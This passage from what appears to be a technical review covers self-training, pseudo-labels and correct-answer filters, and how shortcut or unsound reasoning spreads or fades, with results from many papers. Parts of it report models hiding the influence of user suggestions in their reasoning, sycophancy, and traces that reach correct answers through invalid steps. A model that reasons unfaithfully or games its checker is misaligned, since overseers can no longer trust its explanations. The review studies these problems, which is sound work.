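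The proof is a more careful version of the vote over ten ships. In the example with 10% errors, if the student copies half of the mistakes, it copies mistakes on 5% of all pictures. The neighborhood of those pictures covers at least 30% of the pictures. At most 10% of the pictures have wrong labels, so at least 20% are neighbors with correct labels, and a student that treats neighbors alike must get those wrong too. It therefore disagrees with the pseudo-labels on at least 25% of the pictures, made up of that 20% and the 5% where it corrected a mistake. A student that got everything right would disagree on only 10%. Copying leads to more disagreement than correcting every mistake as long as the copied mistakes cover more than 2% of the pictures. The theorem allows another 2% for new mistakes on pictures with correct labels, which brings the bound to 4%.

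Nobody can check every small set of real pictures, so Wei and colleagues tested one set of artificial ones. They trained a classifier on ten broad classes of pictures from an image generator, and it got 6.26% of them wrong. For 20% of randomly drawn pictures, they found a misclassified picture nearby by changing each pixel by an average of 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. That 20% is about 3.2 times the error rate, barely above the factor of 3 that the theorem requires, and the definition covers every small set, not just the one they tested. Self-training raised accuracy from 93.74% to 95.69%. It also corrected misclassified pictures more often when a correctly labeled neighbor was closer, which is good evidence that this kind of voting happens.

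Much of the benefit can come from requiring the model to give similar inputs the same answer. When Wei and colleagues moved a digit classifier from plain handwritten digits to digits on colored backgrounds, pseudo-labels alone raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.7%. Adding a penalty for changing its answer under small perturbations raised it to 79.8%. Pseudo-labels alone helped on all six pairs of datasets they tried, but on one of the other pairs the penalty added only 0.3 points.

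*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) extended the theory to students that give most, but not all, neighbors the same label. It also applied the theory to text, where the neighbors of a passage are its paraphrases. The teacher was a crude rule that called a movie review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and skipped the rest. The rule mislabeled 11% of the negative reviews it covered and 33% of the positive ones. A student trained on its labels mislabeled 4% of the negative reviews and 35% of the positive ones. Measured expansion was much lower for the positive reviews. The calculated error bounds, 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones, correctly indicated which errors the student would remove.

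The student in this experiment used pretrained sentence representations. A student that only counted words could have learned the rule along with its mistakes. The argument therefore holds only if the student cannot easily reproduce its teacher's mistakes. This seriously limits how well it applies to self-training, because the student and teacher are usually the same model or copies of it, and the model can represent the mistakes it already makes.

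### When the weight on a spurious feature shrinks

A shortcut is a harder test than scattered errors because it produces the same mistake on every example of a certain kind. Chen, Wei and colleagues studied whether a classifier can unlearn a shortcut by training on its own predictions (*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, 2020).

Each of their examples has a signal feature *x*₁, which determines the label, and a spurious feature *x*₂. Both go with the label in the labeled data. In the unlabeled data, *x*₂ is Gaussian noise that has nothing to do with the label or the signal. The classifier calculates a score,

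score = *w*₁·*x*₁ + *w*₂·*x*₂,

and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. After ordinary training on the labeled data, it trains on the unlabeled data by entropy minimization, which means making its own predictions more confident. In the simplified form that Chen and colleagues analyze, the loss for each example is exp(−|score|). They rescale the weights to a fixed length after every step, so the classifier cannot lower the loss just by enlarging them all. They prove that this procedure is identical to pseudo-labeling with labels that the classifier updates after every step.

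Self-training can shrink the weight on a spurious feature even though nothing in the loss refers to that feature. Suppose the signal contributes 3 to the score and the spurious feature adds or subtracts 1, equally often. The score is then 4 or 2, and the average loss is (e^−4 + e^−2)/2, or about 0.077. Without the spurious feature, the score would always be 3 and the loss about 0.050, so reducing the feature's weight lowers the loss. The pseudo-label follows the signal in both cases, so the spurious feature agrees with the label when the score is 4 and opposes it when the score is 2. The loss is steeper at 2 than at 4, so the examples where the feature opposes the label pull its weight down about seven times as hard as the others push it up.

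If the signal contributes nothing, as in the first of the paper's two failure examples, the score is 1 or −1, the pseudo-label always follows the spurious feature, and the loss is e^−1, or about 0.37. A larger weight on the spurious feature would lower the loss further, so the weight grows. In this two-valued version, the weight switches between shrinking and growing exactly where the signal and the spurious feature contribute equally. For a Gaussian spurious feature that contributes noise with a standard deviation of 1, the paper's bound guarantees that training pushes the weight down on examples where the signal contributes at least about 2.5.

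A classifier that ignored the signal would be easy to spot, because it would do no better than chance on the unlabeled data. The other failure example is more troubling, because the classifier starts out right 99.5% of the time. Suppose the signal contributes 10 for 99% of examples and nothing for the remaining 1%, and the spurious feature again adds or subtracts 1. The loss is almost flat for the 99%, where the classifier is confident, so the 1% push the weight on the spurious feature up about 70 times as hard as the 99% pull it down. Self-training therefore makes the classifier rely more on the spurious feature.

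Chen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the signal comes in a mixture of smooth, single-peaked clusters, which provides examples of intermediate confidence. The clusters must be far enough from the boundary between the classes. The starting classifier must have a low loss on the unlabeled data, substantial weight on the signal, and only a small contribution to its score from the spurious feature. Their main theorem is that, under these assumptions, the length of the spurious weights falls below any chosen ε after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). If the signal is a single number with a Gaussian distribution in each class, a sufficiently accurate starting classifier converges to the best possible classifier.

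### Colored digits and hair color

Chen and colleagues then tested neural networks on pictures. In colored MNIST, the shape of a handwritten digit is the signal and its color is the spurious feature. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to predict gender, and in the labeled photographs all of the men and none of the women were blond.

| Task | Link in the labeled data | Accuracy on new data before self-training | After |
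|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ten classes | Color matches the digit 95% of the time | 82% | 91% |
| Colored MNIST, ten classes | Color matches the digit 97% of the time | 72% | 67% |
| Colored MNIST, two classes | Color partly matches the class | 94% | 96% |
| CelebA | Hair color always matches gender | 81% | 88% |

The two ten-class results are the most informative, because a difference of two percentage points in the link between color and digit determined whether self-training helped or hurt. The network that got worse had scored 98% on held-out labeled digits, where color still matched, so a developer could not have predicted the decline from that score alone.

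On CelebA, most of the errors that self-training corrected were on pictures of blond women and non-blond men, as expected if the network was relying less on the shortcut. The unlabeled photographs had the dataset's natural mix of hair colors, and most blond people in CelebA are women. Hair color was therefore misleading in the new data, not just uninformative as the theorem assumes. The network also kept training on the labeled photographs. In the two-class digit task, a successful run of self-training corrected errors on 349 of 10,000 test pictures but introduced errors on 86 that the network had previously got right.

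*Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similarly sharp threshold in a related model, where the spurious feature predicts the label perfectly in the labeled data and not at all in the unlabeled data. If the signal separates the classes by at least the standard deviation of the spurious feature in the unlabeled data, self-training reaches almost perfect accuracy. If the separation is much smaller, accuracy falls to about chance, because the first pseudo-labels already depend on the spurious feature.

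A better starting model shifts this threshold. Garg and colleagues first used contrastive pretraining, which trains a network to represent altered copies of the same picture similarly. On eight benchmarks where the new pictures differed from the labeled ones, average accuracy was 48.9% with ordinary training, 57.0% with self-training, 62.4% with contrastive pretraining and 67.6% with both. When the labeled and unlabeled pictures came from the same source, adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.1%. Self-training helped most where the unlabeled data could expose features that no longer predicted the label.

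These successes thus depend on a decent starting model and on unlabeled data in which the spurious link is broken. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that such conditions are hard to regard as practical. There is also evidence that breaking the link does not always help. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) trained strong image models on pseudo-labels from weaker ones, using tasks such as classifying birds whose backgrounds usually match their type. When the weaker model had learned from pictures with few exceptions to this pattern, the stronger models outperformed it if the unlabeled pictures had equally few exceptions, but the improvement shrank as the unlabeled pictures became more balanced.

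The two results seem to conflict probably because the teacher that Liu and colleagues used never changed. Its labels were probably least reliable on the exceptions, so a balanced set contained more bad labels. In the loop that Chen and colleagues analyzed, each correction immediately improves the next labels. They also found that, for the same computing time, updating the labels constantly gave higher accuracy on the colored digits than updating them in a few long rounds. If this carries over to reasoning, reinforcement learning, which keeps drawing fresh traces, is more likely to remove a shortcut than one round of rejection sampling from a fixed model.

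### The same conditions for reasoning traces

The way correct examples outvote incorrect ones in a classifier does not transfer directly to models that write text. If nine in ten kept traces for a type of problem start with a sound step and one starts with an unsound step, a classifier would settle on the sound step. A language model trained on sampled traces learns the proportions and keeps writing the unsound step about a tenth of the time. The filter has to remove the error unless the model always writes its most likely next word or someone takes a majority vote over its answers.

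A decent starting model would already reason soundly on most problems where the shortcut and the sound method give different answers. Accuracy on the training problems cannot establish this, just as 98% accuracy on matching colors could not. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge a weaker requirement, that the model must start above chance. GPT-2, which is older and smaller than GPT-J, could not begin to improve through self-training even on arithmetic. They also warn that questions with only two possible answers produce many poor traces, since a guess is right half the time.

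*RL-STaR* (2024) proves a result closer to a convergence theorem for reasoning. It analyzes the loop that Zelikman and colleagues introduced, under simplifying assumptions, including that each step depends only on the state left by the previous one. The result also requires the starting model to do better than a randomly initialized one at every step, with at most one exception. Under these conditions, wrong steps can still enter the training data in traces that reach the right answer, but this becomes less and less likely over the rounds.

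Suppose a problem takes two steps, the model gets each right 70% of the time, and two wrong steps always cancel, as in the shirt trace. Then 49% of traces are sound and 9% reach the right answer through two mistakes. The correct-answer filter discards the other 42%, and each step is right in 84% of the traces that remain. If the model got each step right only 40% of the time, 16% of traces would be sound and 36% would pass through canceling mistakes, so each step would be right in only 31% of the kept traces. The filter therefore improves the steps of a model that gets each one right more than half the time, and worsens those of a model that gets each one right less than half the time.

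But the example treats the two steps as independent, and a language model bases each step on everything it has written so far. It can therefore learn the two shirt mistakes as a pair. Once the second reliably follows the first, the pair passes the filter as often as sound reasoning does, and the filter stops reducing its share. More generally, a model that writes a sequence can keep a bad step and repair its consequences later. In the linear model of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, the spurious feature has a single weight, and every example where the feature opposes the label pulls that weight down.

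The other condition, a broken link, depends on which problems are chosen. The shirt shortcut always works when the prices add up to $100. If new problems include $60 shirts and come with known answers, the correct-answer filter rejects the shortcut, and the model needs to use the sound method only some of the time. If the majority label replaces the known answers, the model must also start out using the sound method more often than the shortcut. If the prices still add up to $100, neither filter separates the two methods. This is common because developers often sample from the same training problems in every round, as Zelikman and colleagues did.

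Language models tend to reason toward an answer that the user has suggested, usually without mentioning the suggestion. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) deliberately broke this link between suggestion and reasoning. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo reason about multiple-choice questions with no suggestion in the prompt, then added a suggestion of a randomly chosen answer to each question and fine-tuned the model to produce its original reasoning anyway. They did not use the correct answers in training. Because the suggestions were random, following them could not help the model predict the original reasoning.

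The effect was measured by how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favored it. On tasks outside the training set, this fell from 23 percentage points to 3 for user suggestions. For eight other kinds of bias absent from training, such as a black square next to the correct options in the worked examples, it fell from 43 points to 27 on average. It fell only to 38 in a control model trained on its own reasoning without added suggestions, so most of the improvement came from including the suggestions in training. The training also reduced biased but logically coherent reasoning, which a check of individual steps could easily miss, from 27.2% of responses to 15.1% on one test.

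*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same method made Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much newer model, less susceptible to irrelevant cues. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, cites these successes but also Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can amplify sycophancy. The source of the training target may explain the difference. Chua and colleagues took it from the model's responses to prompts without the cue, so the model became consistent with its better behavior.

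This works only if someone knows the cue and can remove it. Chua and colleagues also tested a bias in which the model's preference between two texts depends on their order. No sentence in the prompt causes this bias, and their method reduced it only from 51 points to 49, no better than the control. Deleting a sentence would not remove the shirt shortcut either. Someone would have to notice that the prices always add up to $100 and write problems in which they do not.

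## The case that flawed reasoning steps do little harm

If unsound steps barely affect a model's answers, it matters less whether self-training spreads or removes them. Some researchers think the effect is this small, because writing a trace can make a right answer more likely even when the trace is not a valid argument for it. On this view, filtering for sound steps improves accuracy little and may reduce it, since every filter shrinks the training set.

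Unsound steps could make a model less accurate on new problems, or make its reasoning traces useless to a reader who wants to know how it reached an answer. The debate often treats these two harms as one. A model that wrote both mistakes from the shirt example but still gave the correct price of $96 for two $60 shirts would mislead its reader without losing any accuracy.

### Traces from the wrong maze

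Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained a language model of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The traces came from A*, a search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and always picks the one with the lowest total of steps taken to reach it plus estimated steps remaining. A trace records each square that A* adds to the list or finishes with, along with both numbers.

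For a second model, they shuffled the traces among the 500,000 training mazes. Each maze kept its correct path, but the trace before the path described a search through another maze with a different start and goal. They did this for two kinds of training maze and tested the models on familiar and unfamiliar kinds.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy with correct traces | Accuracy with swapped traces |
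|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | The same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mazes without loops | Loop-free mazes with long corridors | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Mazes without loops | Caves with loops | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | The same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Caves with loops | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Randomly placed walls | Mazes without loops | 40.8% | 45.8% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were solving, yet they matched or beat the others in almost every comparison. The traces still helped, since a model trained without traces, on only loop-free mazes and their paths, solved just 10.0% of such mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the intermediate text helps because it is consistent, regardless of its meaning.

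Swapped traces don't represent the unsound traces that survive a filter very well, though. The swap was random, so nothing in a trace predicts the path that follows, and the model has to learn to find the path from the maze itself. The mistakes in the shirt trace are specific to the shirt problem and lead to its answer, so a model can learn to rely on them. Accuracy fell when Setlur and colleagues inserted spurious steps that fit the problems.

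A filtered training set also mixes sound and unsound traces, and mixtures did worse in the maze experiments. With 50,000 training mazes, accuracy dropped to 64.7% when Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a quarter of the traces and to 60.0% when they swapped three quarters. When they swapped all of them, accuracy was at least as high as with correct traces.

Results from a pretrained model are less favorable to this view. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes. The model scored higher on every kind of unfamiliar maze when trained on correct traces than when trained on swapped ones, with 99.3% against 76.6% on mazes with long corridors and 53.4% against 38.1% on caves. Training on swapped traces mostly did no better than training on paths alone. This is probably the more relevant comparison because filtered self-training normally starts from a pretrained model,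 although Qwen3-8B may have seen similar mazes before.

The harm from swapped traces is also clearer on problems longer than those in training. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap on synthetic word problems, training 124-million-parameter models on problems with up to 15 operations. On new problems in that range, the model trained on swapped traces answered 82% correctly, somewhat fewer than a model trained on answers alone. On problems with 20 to 23 operations, it scored about 17%, little more than the 15% it would have got by always answering zero. A model trained on correct traces scored 83% at 20 operations and 58% at 23.

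Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the opening sentences of each training trace and left the rest intact. With about a fifth of the text scrambled, the model scored 60% on problems with 23 operations, as good as with clean traces, although none of the traces it generated passed the step check. With 29% scrambled, it scored 28%. So a trace can be useful even if parts of it are invalid, but on long problems most of the calculation has to be intact.

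### The cost of discarding traces

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a case in which filtering lowered accuracy. They wanted to shorten the traces of reasoning models. They had a model write traces for 1,000 hard problems, then tested how much of each trace a second model, which normally answers briefly, needed to see to reach the right answer. They trained the reasoning model on only that much of the trace, which could be none of it, the opening part, or all of it if no part was enough.

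Fan and colleagues then compared training on all 1,000 traces with training on only the 421 that reached right answers. The model trained on the full set scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, two mathematics contests of 30 problems each, while the model trained on the filtered set scored 43.3% and 33.3%. They argue that the filter mostly removed long, exploratory traces on hard problems, from which a model can learn to break a problem down, check intermediate results and correct itself. The standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens in the full set and 8,300 in the filtered set.

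This is weak evidence that unsound steps are harmless. The filtered set was less than half the size of the full one, which could explain the gap by itself. The gap is two problems on AIME and six on HMMT, and the scores seem to come from one attempt per problem. Fan and colleagues' main results average 16 attempts, and in those the full method scored 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT, with the HMMT score no better than the filtered set's. The model scored 73.3% and 40.0% before this training, so both versions made it much worse on AIME. The filter also checked only answers, not steps.

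*OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of how to build training sets from a stronger model's traces, avoids the problem of unequal size by comparing several filters using 31,600 examples each. In mathematics, randomly chosen examples led to an average score of 64.8%, while examples that a GPT model had judged correct led to 61.4%. Training on all 63,200 examples gave 65.6%. Checking answers did not improve the score here and may have lowered it slightly.

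It is less clear whether lost exploration explains such results. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which trains models to reason about images and text, reports that filtering by difficulty or length lowered performance, and attributes the drop to lost variety. But *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B improved when the most frequently branching traces were removed, and those are the exploratory traces that Fan and colleagues want to keep.

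In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how much error in its training data a model can tolerate. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on solutions to the MATH training problems. The model reached 17% accuracy with human-written solutions, 23% with a larger model's traces that ended in right answers, and 19% with the larger model's traces that ended in wrong answers. They suggest that the wrong-answer traces beat human solutions because they resemble what the small model would write anyway and are often only partly wrong.

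They then had the larger model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with its right-answer traces. Accuracy fell from 23% to 18% when a quarter of the training set was flawed, to 14% when half was, and to 8% when all of it was, which is below the 12% that the model scored before training. So flawed reasoning can lower accuracy if there is enough of it and the flaws are serious. But these solutions also ended in wrong answers, which may have caused some of the drop, and a correct-answer filter would have removed them.

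### Defects that reappear in the student

In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) reply to the view that flaws in traces hardly matter. A demonstrator model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, attempted 2,500 contest and olympiad problems, and a tutor model, Google's Gemini 2.5, compared each finished attempt with a human-written solution. If the attempt failed, the tutor cut the trace back to its last useful paragraph and added a hint in the demonstrator's style, and the demonstrator continued from there. Hints grew stronger when the demonstrator stalled, from naming the next goal to carrying out the next step. The researchers then trained a smaller student model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the finished traces and tested it without a tutor.

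Mahdavi and colleagues trained the same student on five sets of traces. They tested it on 90 AIME problems and on 1,440 attempts at olympiad proofs, each graded from 0 to 7. When a proof attempt did not end on its own, they cut it off and had the student write up its work so far. The last column gives the share of these cut-off attempts in which the student had begun to repeat itself.

| Training set | Traces | AIME accuracy | Proofs scoring 6 or more | Proof attempts with self-hints | Repetition in cut-off attempts |
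|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided attempts | 2,500 | 60.6% | 20 | 0% | 51% |
| Successful unaided attempts | 768 | 59.9% | 29 | 0% | 55% |
| All accepted traces from the tutored process | 2,130 | 61.5% | 25 | 30.6% | 87% |
| The same, without damaged traces | 2,009 | 64.4% | 41 | 30.6% | 80% |
| The same, also without excessive hinting | 1,790 | 64.2% | 45 | 23.7% | 70% |

The tutor had clumsily shortened most of the 121 damaged traces, and in some others the working had spilled into the final solution. They made up less than 6% of the set, yet removing them raised AIME accuracy by about three points and the number of high-scoring proofs from 25 to 41. The average proof score fell from 1.21 to 1.15, so the model finished more good proofs but produced slightly fewer partial ones.

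Mahdavi and colleagues next removed 219 traces in which even the strongest hints had produced no progress. Accuracy hardly changed, but the student ended 927 proof attempts on its own rather than 820, and it repeated itself less. They had predicted both improvements from the defects in the traces, which makes it more likely that removing the defective traces caused them.

The student also learned to write hint-like passages of its own at difficult points, which neither student trained without hints ever did. Students trained on sets with more hinting wrote more of these self-hints and repeated themselves more. Mahdavi and colleagues call these associations, since the sets also differ in size and in the problems they cover. A copied habit need not be harmful, as attempts with a self-hint scored slightly higher than attempts without one on the same problem, by 0.08 to 0.16 points on average.

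The table shows that keeping only the successful unaided attempts removed more than two thirds of the traces, including every failure, but changed AIME accuracy by no more than a point. In this comparison, the failed traces were less valuable than Fan and colleagues suggest, and they also did little damage.

### What a reader can learn from a trace

A developer could accept all these accuracy results and still have reason to care about unsound steps. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models further with GRPO. The model that had learned from correct traces of mazes with randomly placed walls improved its accuracy on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its right answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The share of all attempts that were both right and valid therefore fell from about 46% to 39%, a decline that a developer tracking only accuracy would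 have missed. In contrast, the traces of the model trained on loop-free mazes stayed about 98% valid as its accuracy rose.

Filtering for sound steps may not prevent this harm on unfamiliar problems. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model only on valid traces. On problems with 15 operations, the longest it had trained on, just 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, but this rose to 31.6% on problems with 23 operations. About half of those invalid traces had no error of form or arithmetic and failed only when a program compared them with the problem, usually because a step had used the wrong quantity.

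A model can also write a correct trace and then give a wrong answer. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that a small Llama model fine-tuned on correct traces did so in up to 51.8% of samples on one question-answering test. Even a valid trace with a right answer may leave out what led the model to that answer, such as the user suggestions that Chua and colleagues studied. Puduppully and colleagues say their checks do not test for such omissions.

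Reasoning traces that train a model well can be hard for people to follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of trace by fine-tuning four models to answer questions about events that overlap in time. Long traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, and short, correct traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts gave the lowest. For each kind of trace, 25 people then rated whether they could follow each step without confusion. The median rating was 3.46 out of 5 for the R1 traces and 4.84 for the program's. The R1 traces were much wordier, which may explain both why they trained models better and why people rated them lower.

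Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should train on whatever traces work best and write explanations for users separately. Separate explanations would make the output easier to read, but they could still leave out the shortcut that produced the answer.

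## What a correct-answer filter lets through

Unsound traces can make up a large share of what a correct-answer filter keeps and still become rarer with each round of training. Whether they become rarer or more common depends on how often they pass the filter compared with sound traces, so counting the unsound traces that pass is not enough to show whether training entrenches spurious reasoning.

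### Two methods under one filter

An idealized calculation shows how quickly the mix can change. Suppose a model has only two ways of solving a type of problem, a shortcut and a sound method. The filter keeps a fraction *a* of the attempts that use the shortcut and a fraction *b* of the attempts that use the sound method, some of which go wrong through slips. After each round of training, the model uses the two methods in exactly the proportions of the kept set. The odds of the shortcut, meaning its share divided by the share of the sound method, then change by a fixed factor:

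new odds = old odds × *a*/*b*

If the shortcut starts in 30% of traces, and *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.6, its share rises to 39% after one round and 76% after five. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8, it falls to 21% after one round and 4% after five. The starting share affects only how long the change takes. With the first pair of pass rates, a shortcut that begins in 1% of traces appears in more than half of them after twelve rounds.

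Real training is more complicated than this. A model has more than two methods, never copies the kept set exactly, and can both use a method more often and get better at carrying it out.

Pass rates also depend on the problems. Say the shortcut relies on a cue, such as prices that add up to $100. It always gives the right answer where the cue holds and does so 25% of the time where the cue fails, while the sound method succeeds 70% of the time everywhere. If the cue fails on a fraction *q* of the problems, the overall pass rate of the shortcut is

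(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0.25 = 1 − 0.75*q*

This is below 0.7 only if *q* is above 0.4, so the shortcut keeps spreading unless the cue fails on more than 40% of the problems. Few training sets would meet that condition by accident, but it gets easier to meet as the model improves. If the sound method succeeded 95% of the time, the cue would have to fail on only about 7% of the problems. Close to the threshold, a small change reverses the outcome. Similarly, self-training on Chen and colleagues' colored digits helped with a 95% link between color and digit and hurt with a 97% link.

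Keeping every trace with a correct answer gives extra weight to problems where the shortcut works, because more traces pass there. Keeping the same number of traces from each problem would remove that extra weight. A shortcut with a 30% share would then start to shrink once the cue failed on 32% of the problems.

Researchers met an early form of this problem in semantic parsing, where a parser turns a question into a formal query and runs it on a database. Lan, He and colleagues (2021) explain in *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* that the training data usually contain only questions and answers, not the correct queries. If a question asks for a television producer's first wife, a query that omits "first" still returns the right answer for every producer who has married only once. Researchers call such a query a spurious program. It fails only for producers who have married more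 than once, so its pass rate depends on how many of them appear in the training questions.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar rule for GRPO when the program that checks answers is unreliable. They treat each problem as a choice among a few recurring modes of reasoning, some of which lead to right solutions and some to wrong ones. The checker accepts a fraction TPR (the true positive rate) of the right solutions and a fraction FPR (the false positive rate) of the wrong ones. In the simplest case, with one mode of each kind, the probability *p* that the model writes a wrong solution changes at the rate

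d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)², where *J* = TPR − FPR.

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so wrong solutions die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. If *J* is zero, training has no systematic effect. As long as *J* is positive, a noisier checker slows training without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with *J* = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker.

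To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They used unit tests to determine the reward, but flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on its first try.

| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
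| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The reversal came where the equation predicts. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly complete for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that the true value of *J* may have been lower, because programs that ran past the length limit scored zero even if they were on the right track. The claim that noise affects only the speed of training has less support. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps, and it is unclear whether they would have caught up.

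At *J* = 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more damage than rejecting right ones. About 87% of the model's programs were wrong at the start, so a checker that accepted 70% of them rewarded many wrong programs. By the equation, this makes σ more than twice as large as with the other checker and early learning correspondingly slower, which may explain the greater damage. When the aim is sound reasoning, a correct-answer filter makes this more harmful kind of error. It rarely rejects a trace whose steps are all valid, but it accepts some traces that contain an invalid step.

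Rad and colleagues do not apply *J* to reasoning. In their experiment "good" means a right solution, so a check against a known answer has *J* = 1 however bad the reasoning is. If "good" instead means an attempt by the sound method, TPR becomes *b*, FPR becomes *a*, and the rule gives the same result as the two-method calculation, which is that the shortcut spreads if *a* is larger than *b*. But the noise in their experiment is random, so a model cannot learn which wrong programs will pass. It can learn a shortcut, because the shortcut passes for the same reason every time.

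GRPO can also favor a shortcut that passes no more often than the sound method. When several modes earn the same reward, Rad and colleagues show, the mode that starts out most common gradually displaces the rest. If *y*_i is the share of mode *i* among right solutions, it changes in proportion to

*y*_i × (*y*_i − sum of all the squared shares).

Suppose the shortcut produces 60% of the right solutions and the sound method 40%. The sum of squares is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, which lies between the two shares, so the shortcut grows and the sound method shrinks, even though the checker always accepts both. *Differential Smoothing* describes this bias. The two-method calculation, in which equal pass rates leave the shares unchanged, does not include it. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model. Rad and colleagues find that this penalty stops any mode from taking over completely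 but does not change which way training pushes the shares.

Dividing by σ can also make a shortcut that spans many problems harder to remove as it becomes more common. In the earlier example, the shortcut succeeds 25% of the time where its cue fails, and the sound method succeeds 70% of the time everywhere. Under GRPO with very large groups, a shortcut with a 30% share shrinks only if the cue fails on more than 45% of the problems, and one with a 90% share only if it fails on more than 64%. At the 90% share, nearly every trace is right on the problems where the cue holds, so σ is small there and the sound method's few failures are penalized heavily. Small groups weaken this effect, because about 78% of groups of eight would contain only right answers on those problems, and such groups contribute nothing to the update.

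### How much unsound reasoning passes

Puduppully and colleagues provide the most exact count, because they use synthetic word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. For their model trained on valid traces, the share of correct answers reached through invalid reasoning rose from 7.5% on problems with 20 operations to 31.6% on those with 23. Training the model for twice as long did not change the pattern.

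These counts also allow a rough estimate of how often invalid traces pass the filter. Of 4,096 problems with 23 operations, the model answered 2,376 correctly, 750 of them with an invalid trace. If nearly all of its 1,720 wrong answers also came with invalid traces, the model wrote about 2,470 invalid traces, and 30% of them reached the right answer. A correct-answer filter would then have cut the share of invalid traces roughly in half, from about 60% to 31.6%. Puduppully and colleagues did not train on filtered traces, so this estimate covers what one round of filtering would select, not what a model would learn from it.

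Some of the 750 invalid traces reached the correct answer by luck, since all arithmetic in these problems is modulo 23 and zero is a common answer. Others contain a mistake that didn't change the answer. In one problem, the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of salivary glands in a manatee are both 21. A trace that uses the first in place of the second fails the check, even though every value it calculates is correct. The check should reject this trace, because a model that learned the substitution would get problems wrong when the two numbers differ.

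Correct answers are much more often lucky when a model attempts very hard problems many times. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, Deng (2026) trained Mathstral-7B with a variant of GRPO in which each prompt included a failed attempt at a different problem. Deng compared the trained model with three others, including the original Mathstral, on 90 problems from the 2024 to 2026 AIME contests, with 4,096 attempts per problem. Two larger language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, independently audited 239 traces that had reached the right answer. They agreed on 228, and the other 11 were settled by a second review by Claude and by hand. The audit found that 231 of the 239 traces (96.7%) contained an error that undermined the argument.

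One of the audited problems asks for the probability that two players each collect at least two coins before a third player collects any. The answer is 7/54, which the contest encodes as 754. The original Mathstral got this right in 6 of its 4,096 attempts. In the attempt that Deng reproduces, the model adds 1/9, 1/18 and 1/18 and gets 7/18 instead of 2/9. As with the two shirts, it then reaches the correct answer through a second mistake, multiplying 7/18 by 1/27 and getting 7/54 instead of 7/486.

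The 96.7% comes only from problems that the newly trained model solved at least once and some other model never did, or the reverse, so it is not a general rate. Most of the problems Deng audited are ones that a model almost never gets right. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 4,096 random guesses would include about four right ones. A model that cannot solve a problem at all would therefore be expected to get a few right answers in thousands of attempts.

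Random guessing cannot explain every case, though. On a problem about the divisors of 17017^17, a version of Mathstral trained with GRPO but without the drafts reached the correct answer in 157 of 4,096 attempts, and Gemini judged the reasoning wrong in 151 of those. A correct-answer filter would have kept all 157 traces, 96% of them unsound by Gemini's judgment. But if the other six were the only acceptable traces among all the attempts, filtering would have raised the acceptable share from 0.15% to 3.8%, a factor of about 26. Whether that helps depends on how much a model can learn from six good traces mixed with 151 bad ones.

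### Guesses in short traces

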